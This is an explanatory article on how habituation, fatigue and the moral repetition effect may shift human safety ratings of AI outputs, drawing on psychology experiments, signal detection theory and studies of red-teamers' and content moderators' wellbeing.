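# Habituation and fatigue effects in human evaluation of repeated AI outputs

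## Human safety ratings and the ways repetition can change them

Habituation and fatigue effects are changes in how people judge AI outputs, caused by seeing many similar outputs or by working at the task for a long time. People who check AI outputs for safety often read long runs of items, many of them similar. A person who marks a threatening message as severe in the morning may mark a nearly identical one as mild in the afternoon, which would improve the model's safety score even though the model is no safer.

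Few experiments have directly tested how repetition affects human safety ratings. Most of the evidence comes from studies of animals startled by noise, students listening to tones, people reading news headlines, and inspectors working on production lines. The concepts from these studies apply to safety ratings more easily than the numerical results do.

### Raters and red-teamers

A rater scores or labels AI outputs, for example for harmfulness. A red-teamer tries to make a model produce harmful outputs in order to find its faults. One person can do both jobs. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks that people did for Sparrow, an older DeepMind chatbot built to answer questions with evidence from web searches. In one task, raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible continuations.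 In the other, each participant saw a single rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, held a conversation meant to lead the model into breaking it, and then reported whether the model had followed it.

The team used these labels to train reward models, which predict how a human would judge a new output, and then used the reward models to train Sparrow further. The labels also provided the main safety figure, which was that Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where participants tried to make it do so. If participants had grown more lenient as they worked, the measured violation rate would have been too low. The reward models would also have learned the laxer standard, and training with them would have carried it into the next version of the chatbot. Any decision based on the 8% figure, such as which version to prefer, would have relied on an underestimate.

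Because human supervision depends on the state of the raters, Glaese and colleagues gave them a tutorial and comprehension checks, surveyed their well-being, and let them skip sensitive rules without penalty. Raters still sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

Depending on the project, raters may label an output safe or unsafe, score its severity, choose between outputs, or report how surprising or alarming an output was. These responses don't necessarily change together. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron studied the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a wrongdoing less harshly after reading about it several times. They asked for separate ratings from 0 to 100 of how unethical, how unusual and how infuriating each act was. A form with a single severity score can't separate those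 reactions. A red-teamer can be bored by instructions for making a weapon and still call them dangerous, which is what a safety team wants.

Scores also vary without rater drift, which is any change over time in how a rater scores outputs of the same quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), on the ratings behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, flagged cases in which annotators' harmfulness ratings for two prompts with the same meaning were more than 30 points apart. The paper favors the explanation that annotators formed their criteria on the spot from whatever wording stood out, but it allows that their preferences may be very unstable. In other cases, annotators rated the more harmful of two prompts as less harmful by more than 15 points. The paper tentatively attributes these reversals to annotators not engaging seriously with the content, though they may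 instead have held unusual values. Whatever the cause, one changed score is poor evidence of drift, which shows only as a trend across many scores.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response due to repetition of the same or a similar stimulus, and not to tired senses or muscles. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, illustrate it with a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell. After many rings, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn as it did at first. The bell still evokes the same electrical activity in the early auditory pathway, which shows that the cat's ears work. Its neck also works, since another stimulus can produce the full movement. The change must therefore occur somewhere between the early auditory pathway and the muscles, and it is specific to the bell.

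Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) revised the list and added a tenth. Researchers usually test for habituation using four of these features.

- Decline: the response falls with repetition towards a steady level, usually steeply at first and then more slowly. It may rise briefly before it falls.
- Recovery: if the stimulus stops for a while, the response returns at least in part. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline sets in faster.
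- Generalization: the decline carries over to similar stimuli, and less so to dissimilar ones. A rater who has read forty insults should react more weakly to a forty-first in new words, but not much more weakly to a plan for a burglary.
- Dishabituation: after a different stimulus, often a strong one, the response to the *original* stimulus returns. This is separate from the fresh reaction to the new stimulus itself.

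Rankin's tenth feature is long-term habituation, in which some of the weakening of the response lasts hours, days or weeks. This matters for raters who see the same kind of material every working day.

Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, observed most of this pattern in people. They played tones to 24 students, about 14 seconds apart, and measured small changes in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of sweating and so of arousal. The students heard ten identical tones, then one of a different pitch, then the original again. Their responses shrank over the first ten tones, grew at the different one, and were larger when the original tone returned than just before the change. In one condition the students had no task, and in the other they silently counted the tones. Counting made the responses larger and their decline less steady, but they still declined.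 Raters are more like the counting students, since the items matter to their task. That task probably slows habituation in raters too without preventing it, although a sweat response to a tone is very different from a considered judgment of a paragraph.

Habituation is faster when stimuli are weak or close together, and very intense stimuli may produce no visible decline at all. Davis and Egger describe startle experiments on animals in which strong stimuli took longer to lose their effect during the session. But when the experimenters later tested all the animals with the same stimulus, those exposed to strong stimuli had changed more. Long intervals between stimuli likewise gave a slower decline during the session and a larger one on the common test. The decline seen during exposure is therefore a bad measure of what remains afterwards, which is a reason not to assume that mild outputs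 in quick succession do a rater the most lasting harm.

One detailed explanation of this effect is the psychologist Allan Wagner's Sometimes Opponent Processes model. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) tested the model in computer simulations against all ten features. The model treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements. A stimulus can excite only elements that are at rest, and in the standard simulation it excites 80% of them. Excited elements then pass into a refractory state at 10% per time step, and refractory elements return to rest at only 2% per step. If the same stimulus arrives again after 32 steps, about half the elements are still refractory, and the peak response is about half its original size. With enough time, all the elements return to rest and the response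 recovers.

To explain lasting habituation, the model adds an association between the stimulus and its surroundings. The familiar setting comes to call up the expected stimulus in advance, so many elements are already refractory when it appears. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it formed. If that holds for raters, the rating interface may become part of the setting, and a weekend's rest would not fully restore their response on Monday. This inference is tentative because, as Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues note, the classic list rests largely on responses such as leg flexion in cats and startle in rats.

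When the fading response is an emotion, such as anger or disgust, psychologists speak of desensitization.

### Sensitization and the dual-process theory

Repetition can also make a response grow, and this is sensitization. The tenth abusive message of the afternoon may bother a rater more than the first. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repeated stimulation sets off both processes, that they develop independently in the nervous system, and that the behaviour we see is their joint result. In the simplest version the two just add up:

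response = starting response − habituation + sensitization

Groves and Thompson wrote that habituation and sensitization interact, so simply adding their effects is a simplification. Habituation occurs in the pathway for one kind of stimulus, while sensitization is a rise in general arousal that can also strengthen responses to other stimuli. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, a review of research on headache patients, the theory holds that sensitization, if it occurs, prevails early in a session and habituation prevails later. This would explain responses that rise for a few trials and then fall.

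Under this theory, a single rating per output cannot show how much habituation and sensitization have each changed a rater's response. A rater whose alarm starts at 60 on a scale of 100 will report 50 if, by the end of the batch, habituation has removed 25 points and sensitization has added 15. A colleague who starts at 60 and loses 10 points to habituation, with no sensitization, will also report 50. A third, with 20 points each way, will still report 60 and appear unaffected. Davis and Egger make the same point about animal research, where a single measure cannot show which of the two processes a treatment has altered. Later sessions help a little, because sensitization may fade sooner than habituation. But Davis and Egger also describe animals that came to fear the place where they had heard loud noises, and whose startle stayed high there in later sessions. An unpleasant task could plausibly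 have a similar effect on a rater.

Groves and Thompson's theory may be wrong about dishabituation. It explains the returning response as a burst of sensitization added to habituation that continues underneath. If so, the people whose arousal rose most after the odd tone should also have shown the largest return of response to the old one. Steiner and Barry found correlations of only 0.21 and 0.17 between the two, neither statistically significant, and concluded that the odd tone interrupts habituation itself. With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link, so it is evidence against this part of the theory but doesn't disprove it. The result doesn't challenge the idea of two opposed processes, which is the part of the theory that matters for ratings.

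### Fatigue and learning

Early researchers sometimes called habituation "fatigue", according to *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain studies. The words now have separate meanings. In physiology, fatigue is the exhaustion of a sense organ or muscle. For people rating outputs on a screen, a more useful definition is a loss of attention or effort that comes from time on task and is reversed by rest.

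Rest alone cannot distinguish fatigue from habituation, because responses recover from both with rest. A change of stimulus distinguishes them better. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* illustrates this with fruit flies that jump at an odour. Once the flies had stopped jumping, the experimenters shook some of them hard for 75 seconds and let others rest. If the flies were fatigued, shaking should have helped them no more than rest did. When the odour had come at intervals of a minute or more, the shaken flies jumped more than the rested ones, which pointed to habituation. At shorter intervals, the two groups jumped about equally often, which suggested fatigue.

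The equivalent test for a rater would be to slip in a harmful output of a quite different kind. A habituated rater should react to it at full strength, while a tired one should be slow with everything. But novelty can also wake a tired person up. The test can miss habituation too, so a failure to dishabituate is weak evidence of fatigue. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults responded more strongly to a tone of a new pitch, but their response to the old tone did not significantly recover afterwards, possibly because the two tones were too similar.

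Learning is harder to separate from habituation, because psychologists count habituation as a simple form of learning. Here, learning means gaining better knowledge, whereas habituation means reacting less strongly. A rater may lower the score for a certain type of chemical recipe after finding out that the recipe does not work. This change is rater drift under the broad definition, but it is also an improvement. Such knowledge should persist after a break from rating or a shocking item. It should also help the rater tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, which a weaker reaction alone would not.

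### Two ways for a rater to change

Psychologists use signal detection theory to determine whether a rater has become worse at telling outputs apart or has only changed the threshold for judging them. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account. In a safety rater's case, each output produces some impression of harmfulness. Harmful outputs produce stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The rater calls an output harmful when the impression passes a threshold. Calling a harmful output harmful is a hit, and calling a harmless one harmful is a false alarm.

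Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from harmful and from harmless outputs, in standard deviations. (Despite the name it has nothing to do with sensitization.) The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

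The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. A positive c means the rater needs evidence beyond the midpoint before calling an output harmful, and so leans towards "safe".

The table compares a hypothetical fresh rater, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, with two ways the same person might rate a month later. The last column assumes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful.

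| State of the rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Outputs called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 180 |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 | 88 |
| Poorer discrimination | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 300 |

With a 70% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate, the rater still tells harmful outputs from harmless ones as well as before but has raised the threshold for flagging them. At 75% and 25%, the threshold is unchanged and the rater has become worse at telling them apart. Someone who tracked only the share of harmful outputs caught would see much the same decline in both cases. Yet the model's apparent violation rate would halve in the first case and rise by two thirds in the second, even though the model had not changed. Overall accuracy is misleading too. It rises from 90% to about 95% when the threshold goes up, because most outputs are harmless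 and the rater now clears more of them, but the rater also misses 20 more harmful ones.

What a manager should do depends on whether raters have changed their threshold or lost sensitivity. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of threshold. Reminding raters of the standard may bring their threshold back down, but it will not help those who can no longer tell safe outputs from unsafe ones.

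Calculating d′ requires first deciding which outputs are harmful. When raters disagree about this, as they did over Sparrow, d′ measures agreement with a reference label rather than with a fact. The formulas also assume that impressions of harmful and harmless outputs are normally distributed with equal spread. If the standard deviation for harmful outputs were instead 1.5 times that for harmless ones, d′ could change without any change in skill. With the averages still 2.56 harmless-output standard deviations apart, a rater who only raised the threshold, reducing false alarms from 10% to 2%, would show a rise in d′ from about 2.1 to 2.4. Yes-or-no labels cannot reveal this problem. Severity scores can, because each step on the scale acts as a separate threshold, so a five-point scale yields four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates to compare.

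The false alarm rate should rise when people lose sensitivity and fall when they raise their threshold, but a rate already close to zero has little room to fall. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue that this is why many classic vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare targets and miss more of them over time, cannot show which of the two changes occurred. The same problem arises with a safety rater who almost never flags a harmless output.

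The measure c has a different meaning when people choose between outputs. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applied d′ and c to interrogators who had to pick out the AI's answer, or the human's, from a pair. There, c measured a leaning towards one position in the pair, not how much evidence an interrogator required. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that someone who compares items side by side needs no threshold. Applied to Sparrow, this suggests that a rater whose alarm had faded equally for all kinds of harm would keep choosing the same continuation as the best, while their verdicts on rule-breaking shifted. If alarm had faded for insults but not for medical misinformation, the choices could shift as well.

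Real raters rarely match either of the pure cases. Someone with 60% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.90 and a c of about 0.70, so both have changed. Neither number identifies the cause. Habituation might raise a rater's threshold, but so might a change in instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the definition of reasonable doubt given to a jury changes its willingness to convict but not its ability to tell guilty from innocent. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* adds that people adjust the threshold to the rewards and penalties for hits and false alarms. A fall in d′ may come from fatigue, careless work or harder material, or from a change in the model. If harmful outputs become subtler, a rater who hasn't changed might drop from 90% hits to 70%, with false alarms still at 10%. Although only the outputs changed, the formulas then give a d′ of about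 1.81 and a c of about 0.38, as if the rater had become less discerning and more lenient.

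## How repeated exposure lowers surprise and moral alarm

The moral repetition effect, in which people judge familiar wrongdoings less harshly than new ones, is the closest thing to direct evidence on how a rater's alarm might fade. The participants in the experiments were mostly members of the public recruited online, and they mostly judged news headlines. They had no training or rating policy, so the results apply better to a rater's first reaction to an output than to a label reached by working through written rules.

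### From repetition to a milder judgment

According to the main explanation, repeated reading weakens people's anger at a wrongdoing (desensitization). Because people use their anger to judge how wrong something is, their scores fall too. Suppose a chatbot mocks a bereaved user. The reply angers a rater on first reading, and they score its severity at 85 out of 100. By the fifth reading, the rater knows what is coming, feels less anger, and scores it at 80, though they would still call the reply cruel if asked.

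*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 online participants and city residents of 55 nationalities. They rated business misconduct, the sharing of fake news, everyday wrongdoings and violations of basic moral principles. Across this range, people judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it. Repetition also reduced their negative feelings, and those who felt less negative judged less harshly.

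Two competing explanations link repetition to milder scores. The first is that people confuse what is familiar with what is common, and they tend to excuse common acts. The second is that repeated statements seem more true, which could push a moral judgment either way. A real wrongdoing ought to seem worse than an invented one, but people may also make excuses for things they believe happened because they prefer to think the world is just.

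### Headlines that people knew to be false

Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, asked how unethical it would be to publish or share a false headline. A safety team asks a similar question when it judges how bad it is for a model to have produced a text, rather than how bad the events in the text are.

In one experiment, 138 Americans saw six fake political headlines four times each and rated them on qualities such as how funny or interesting they were. They then read that all the headlines in the next part were false, and judged the same six along with six new ones. Their average condemnation was 66.37 out of 100 for the headlines they had seen and 70.44 for the new ones. They were also less inclined to block an acquaintance who posted a familiar headline. Yet they did not believe the familiar headlines any more than the new ones, with accuracy ratings of 1.45 and 1.43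 on a four-point scale, so condemnation can fall without any change in belief.

In a second experiment, with 796 people, a single earlier exposure was enough to produce the effect, although the difference shrank to 1.4 points. In the fourth experiment, 296 people rated headlines without being warned that they were false. They rated familiar headlines as more accurate, more likeable and more popular, and as 4.6 points less unethical to share. When Effron and Raj held accuracy, liking and popularity constant, the estimated effect on ethical ratings fell by more than half, to 2.0 points. They emphasize that it remained significant, but the size of the drop means that belief and liking may matter a good deal when people don't know whether a text is true.

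The participants in that experiment also had to choose four of the twelve headlines to pass on to people in a later study. On average, they picked 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones. Asking raters to choose between outputs instead of scoring them may therefore not protect against the effects of repetition. A rater comparing two chatbot replies could favor one because it closely resembles many they have already read.

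Other laboratories have since found the effect. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed Americans positive stereotypes from a list supplied by ChatGPT, such as that women are nurturing, for two seconds each. Ninety of the participants then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. The average rating was 42.10 for stereotypes they had just seen and 44.20 for the others. This evidence is weak by itself, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) reported a clear conceptual replication of Effron and Raj's work, confirming the general finding without necessarily copying the original procedure.

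The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where a higher score means harsher judgment. The last column, dz, is the average difference between new and repeated items divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a normal curve, a dz of 0.12 means that about 55% of people judge the repeated items more mildly and the rest judge them more harshly.

| Experiment | People | Earlier exposures | New items | Repeated items | dz |
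|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, experiment 1 | 138 | 4 | 70.44 | 66.37 | 0.26 |
| Effron and Raj, experiment 2 | 796 | 1 | 77.13 | 75.74 | 0.15 |
| Effron and Raj, experiment 3, quick judgments | 761 in both groups | 4 | 68.23 | 65.38 | 0.21 |
| Effron and Raj, experiment 3, deliberate judgments | 761 in both groups | 4 | 71.56 | 70.11 | 0.11 |
| Effron and Raj, experiment 4 | 296 | 4 | 57.43 | 52.80 | 0.28 |
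| Mattavelli and colleagues, experiment 2 | 90 | 1 | 44.20 | 42.10 | 0.27 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | 1 to 15 | 80.85 | 79.40 | 0.12 |

### Two weeks of text messages

Most of these experiments put the repetitions and the judgment in one short session. Raters work for days or weeks, with other things on their minds, so their alarm might recover between items. Pillai and colleagues tested the effect under conditions closer to those raters work in.

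Researchers sent headlines about corporate wrongdoing to the phones of American adults for 15 days, one every two hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. One headline was about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby. To make sure that people read the messages, the researchers paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting each headline was. On day 16, the 607 people who completed the study rated 16 false headlines, eight from the messages and eight new. They rated how unethical and how unusual the act was, how angry it made them, and how likely the headline was to be true. The researchers varied which headlines were new to each participant, so differences between the headlines themselves can't explain the result.

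Unethicality ratings averaged 79.40 for repeated headlines and 80.85 for new ones. After allowing for differences between people and between headlines, the estimated drop was 1.43 points. That is about half the 3-point drop in Effron's laboratory experiments with similar headlines, even though many of the texted headlines appeared more often. Participants still thought the acts were very wrong. They are unlikely to have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, because few guessed the purpose of the study. Three of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and 14 more mentioned desensitization or changing feelings.

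The number of views also mattered. Counting the final rating as a view, participants saw each headline 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and a logarithmic curve fitted their scores better than a straight line:

predicted unethicality = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(views)

On this curve, the score falls by about 0.55 points each time the number of views doubles. The predicted score is 80.3 after two views, 79.7 after four, 79.2 after eight and 78.6 after sixteen. The second view lowers the score about ten times as much as the sixteenth does.

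The curve could explain why Effron had earlier found a drop between the first and second readings but no significant change between the second and sixth. It predicts a further drop of only 0.9 points between the second and sixth readings, which an experiment could easily miss. Effron's result had suggested that the effect was all or nothing, but the curve fitted the text-message data better than an all-or-nothing model did.

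If raters follow the same curve, much of the change happens in the first few days, so a team that compares a rater's second week with the fourth may see little drift. The curve may not hold for long rating projects, though. It would give a drop of about 4 points after 200 views, but no participant saw a headline more than 16 times.

### Anger, unusualness and perceived truth

Pillai and colleagues used mediation analysis to compare the ways repetition could affect judgment. This method estimates how much repetition changes an intermediate reaction, such as anger, and how strongly that reaction correlates with the final judgment. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that occurs through the reaction.

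Repeated headlines scored 2.08 points lower on anger, and each additional point of anger was associated with a 0.47-point increase in unethicality ratings. Lower anger therefore accounts for about 0.97 points of the drop in unethicality ratings, or two thirds of the total. Repeated headlines also scored 1.54 points lower on how unusual the acts seemed, but each point of unusualness was associated with an increase of only 0.16 points, so lower unusualness accounts for 0.25 points of the drop. Neither anger nor unusualness accounts for the remaining 0.24 points, which were not statistically significant.

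Unusualness is the closest measure of surprise in these experiments. It fell with repetition but had only a small influence on moral judgments, and Effron's earlier evidence for this effect was mixed. Asking raters how surprising an output is would probably detect more of the change than asking how harmful it is. Some of the drop in surprise may be justified, because a rater who has seen the same dangerous advice fifty times has learned that the model often gives it. But the advice is still just as dangerous, so its severity score should not change.

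Repetition had its largest effect on belief. Average truth ratings rose from 47.33 for new headlines to 51.12 for repeated ones, although all the headlines were false. But higher belief barely affected how unethical the acts seemed. It made moral judgments an estimated 0.08 points more lenient, and the link between truth ratings and moral judgments was not statistically significant.

Perceived truth matters more when raters are checking for misinformation. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* summarizes earlier studies in which repetition made claims seem more true, including rumors, product claims and health information. A rater who repeatedly sees the same false claim about a vaccine may start to find it plausible and label it accurate. This mistake doesn't involve anger, so a procedure that keeps raters' anger from fading when they judge cruelty or abuse might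 not prevent it.

Mediation analysis can't show what causes what. Participants gave all their ratings in the same survey, and someone who had decided an act was not so bad might have reported less anger for that reason. Experiments that change how people make the judgment are better evidence. When Effron told participants to rely on reason rather than emotion, the moral repetition effect disappeared, as expected if the effect depends on emotion.

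Effron and Raj tried something similar in their third experiment. They told one group to go with their first instinct and the other to ignore gut feelings, think hard, and type two reasons before each rating. Repetition lowered condemnation by 2.84 points in the first group and 1.44 in the second. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), but became significant (p = 0.016) when they excluded headlines that participants had mistaken for true. Effron and Raj concluded that they had too little evidence to say deliberation weakens the effect. The experiment had little power to detect a difference of 1.4 points, and its result is compatible with Effron's.

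The deliberating group also rated about 4 points more harshly overall, a bigger difference than repetition made in either group. A team that starts asking for written reasons halfway through a project could therefore shift its scores more than the repetition effect it wanted to prevent.

### How a small drop changes labels

A drop of 1.43 points on a 100-point scale is negligible for a single score, since one person's ratings of equivalent prompts can differ by far more. But errors of that kind go in both directions and largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, while a drop that affects most raters in the same direction stays in the average no matter how many raters are hired.

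Many teams turn scores into labels by means of a cut-off, for example by counting every output above a certain severity as a violation. If repetition lowers all scores by 1.43 points, the outputs that change label are those that would have scored less than 1.43 points above the cut-off. Assume that scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 points and that the cut-off is at the mean. The drop is then 0.07 standard deviations. Near its mean, a normal curve contains about 40% of cases per standard deviation, so the share that changes label is

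0.0715 × 0.40 ≈ 0.029, or about 3%

In a set of 1,000 outputs, the number of violations would fall from 500 to about 471.

The standard deviation of 20 is only an assumption. The variances reported for one experiment in the supplement to *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) imply a standard deviation of about 33 points across all participants and headlines. This wider spread leaves fewer outputs near the cut-off, so about 1.7% of outputs would change label. The paper covers wrongdoings that people hear about from several sources, and hearing about an act from several sources can also suggest that it is notorious and so make judgments harsher.

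The position of the cut-off also matters. If the standard deviation is again 20 and a team counts only outputs that score at least two standard deviations above the mean as violations, the share of violations would fall from 2.3% to 1.9%. Very few outputs change label, but the reported violation rate drops by about 16%, which a developer could mistake for progress. This calculation assumes that repetition lowers extreme scores as much as average ones, which may not be true because habituation to very intense stimuli can be slow or absent.

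These experiments also don't show whether repetition only raises people's criterion for calling something harmful or lowers their sensitivity too. Every headline that Pillai and colleagues used described a wrongdoing, so there were no harmless items that could produce false alarms. If repetition weakens people's reactions to harmful and harmless outputs equally, the result looks like a higher criterion with unchanged sensitivity. If it weakens only their reactions to harmful outputs, the two kinds become harder to tell apart, so sensitivity falls too.

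### From identical to similar outputs

Pillai and colleagues repeated their headlines word for word. A red-teamer who tries small variations of one prompt may come close to this, getting nearly the same answer dozens of times. Most raters, however, see different outputs that resemble each other, such as forty insults, each aimed at a different person.

In one experiment in the supplement to Brady and Effron's work, 1,003 people in the UK rated how unethical corporate wrongdoings were. They had already seen half of the wrongdoings reported twice, in different headlines from different news outlets, and they rated a third version of the headline. They judged the familiar wrongdoings 1.87 points less unethical than the new ones (dz = 0.11). The effect therefore persisted when the wording and source changed.

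The drop may be smaller when the wording changes, though. In a companion experiment, 807 people saw the same headline each time under the name of a different social media user, and the drop was 3.09 points (dz = 0.15), about what Effron had found for repeated headlines with no named source. The gap of 1.2 points between the two experiments is roughly twice its standard error. New wording may have preserved some of the reaction, but news outlets may also be a stronger sign of notoriety than private users are, which would also shrink the drop.

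The companion experiment also asked some participants to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media. Brady and Effron expected this to weaken the effect, but the drop was 3.9 points in that group and 2.3 in the group with private ratings, a difference just short of statistical significance. Raters may therefore show the same effect even when they know colleagues can see their scores.

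In both experiments, the new headline was still about the same wrongdoing. The more important question for raters is whether reading about one wrongdoing softens judgment of a different one of the same kind. Some softening should occur, because habituation generalizes to similar stimuli.

The moral repetition experiments cannot detect this carry-over because they compare repeated items with new items of the same kind, rated by the same people. By day 16, Pillai's participants had received 75 messages about corporate misconduct. If those messages had dulled their reaction to corporate misconduct in general, the participants would have rated the new headlines more mildly too. If desensitization had spread completely from one headline to the next, repeated and new headlines would have received the same score, and the researchers would have found no effect.

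The 1.43 points measure only the extra leniency towards the exact headlines that people had seen before. The total change could be larger, or it could be smaller if a long run of bad news had made people angrier at companies in general. Testing this would require a second group that spent the two weeks reading about something else and then rated the same new headlines. A similar test for raters would compare people who have just read forty insults with people who have just read forty harmless replies, and have both groups score the same new insult.

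### How long the effect lasts

The text-message study suggests that alarm does not fully recover overnight, so keeping sessions short may not be enough to solve the problem. The last message came the day before the final survey for some headlines and four or more days before it for others, yet repeated headlines as a whole still got lower scores.

It is unclear from the study how fast people recover. The researchers bunched some headlines towards the end of the 15 days and spread others evenly, but did not compare the two because the bunched ones were also more recent. The drop was half as large as in the laboratory, but participants also had other messages and daily life between headlines, and the researchers told them that some headlines might be familiar. Any of these differences could have reduced the effect, so the smaller drop does not show that half the effect fades within days.

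Raters may recover less than these participants did, because they return to the same interface every morning, where any habituation tied to the setting would persist. The participants read the messages wherever they happened to be and gave their ratings in an online survey. A two-week study of volunteers also can't show whether years of such work blunt people's reactions more deeply.

### Raters who judge every time

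In most of these experiments, people first rated how interesting or funny an item was, not how wrong it was. Raters of AI outputs assess harmfulness from the start, which may make them less susceptible to the effect of repetition. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which repeated statements seemed more true if people had first rated how interesting they were, but not if they had first rated how truthful they were. If moral judgments work the same way, scoring an output for harm at first would make later scores more stable, and the main experiments would overstate the effect on raters.

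Scores might also stay stable despite habituation. A rater who recognizes an output may repeat the earlier score from memory, even though the output no longer alarms them. They would then give a lower score to the next unfamiliar output of the same kind.

Some rating forms ask how upsetting an output would be to an ordinary user. Repeated exposure can still affect the answers, because people tend to use their own reactions to predict other people's. Duke Today (2014) reports that volunteers who copied out a joke five times found it less funny than those who copied it once, and also expected others to find it less funny. Association for Psychological Science's *How Shocking Will Others Find Lady Gaga?* describes the same bias across three studies by Campbell and his team, in which people whose reactions had dulled poorly predicted how newcomers would respond. Jokes are very different from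 threats or recipes for poison, but a rater who no longer finds a threatening message alarming may well underestimate how much it would frighten the person who receives it.

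## Emotional blunting in red-teamers and content reviewers

People who moderate content or red-team models for a living can see much worse material than the headlines in the moral repetition experiments, sometimes for years, and some say they have become hardened to it. Whether this distorts safety ratings depends on how it affects the reviewer. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, for example, a reviewer may feel less on reading the reply, give it a lower severity score, or miss the harm altogether, perhaps by overlooking a method mentioned in a sympathetic paragraph.

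Any of these changes can happen without the others. A numb reviewer can still give the reply the highest score by following a written rule, and a reviewer who is horrified but tired can overlook the method. In the studies described here, workers reported their feelings, symptoms and sleep, but the studies did not measure whether the workers' labels had changed.

### How red-teaming differs from rating

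Unlike a rater, who receives existing outputs, a red-teamer writes prompts in the role of an imagined malicious user, sometimes after reading up on how such people talk. When the model produces something harmful, the red-teamer records the output, notes how harmful it could be, and starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor" because the worker helps to create the distressing material instead of only observing it.

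This routine could weaken surprise and alarm in several ways. A red-teamer who asks how to poison a neighbor knows roughly what a successful answer will contain, so even the first one may not surprise them much. They may also be too pleased at having beaten the model's defenses to feel much alarm. Once a trick works, they may reuse it and read dozens of nearly identical answers. If they also score the severity of each answer, they will by then have seen far more similar material than most later readers.

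Feeling responsible for the output could counteract emotional blunting. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that red-teamers need an "antagonistic imagination" and that using it can lead to moral injury, which is distress at having violated one's own moral code. This guilt may fade more slowly than surprise. A red-teamer might no longer be surprised by the thirtieth racist joke but still feel bad about having written the prompt. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) report that one red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. They also found that people who were better at making a model misbehave could feel worse about themselves.

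These effects on surprise and alarm are predictions, since none of the studies below compared how red-teamers and raters react to the same outputs.

### What workers say about becoming hardened

In a position paper, Pendse and colleagues draw on earlier research, press accounts and comparisons with other jobs to argue that employers should protect red-teamers' mental health. They did not interview or test any red-teamers. Their claims about desensitization come from studies of content moderators, who seem to develop it naturally as a way of adapting to distressing material. They add that red-teamers could develop compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion caused by one's job, because they always have new harms to anticipate. The paper does not report measurements of how strongly red-teamers react to outputs or how they score them.

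In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. A red-teamer's first abusive conversations with a chatbot may therefore be stressful, but the experiment doesn't show whether the stress would last until the hundredth conversation.

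Zhang and colleagues come closest to direct evidence on red-teamers. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed models, and interviewed 22. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming. One survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion. One interviewee said that frequent exposure to harmful content could harden them to it and cloud their judgment, but this is one worker's impression, and the researchers did not compare it with that person's labels.

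Even if such reports are accurate, red-teaming may not be the cause. Five of the nine red-teamers in the survey also did moderation or labeling. Red-teamers also had less exposure than most respondents, with a median of 15 hours a week, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing or generating content. The researchers found participants through employers and personal referrals, so people who had quit were probably missing. If the most sensitive people leave first, the remaining staff will seem hardened even if nobody's reactions have changed.

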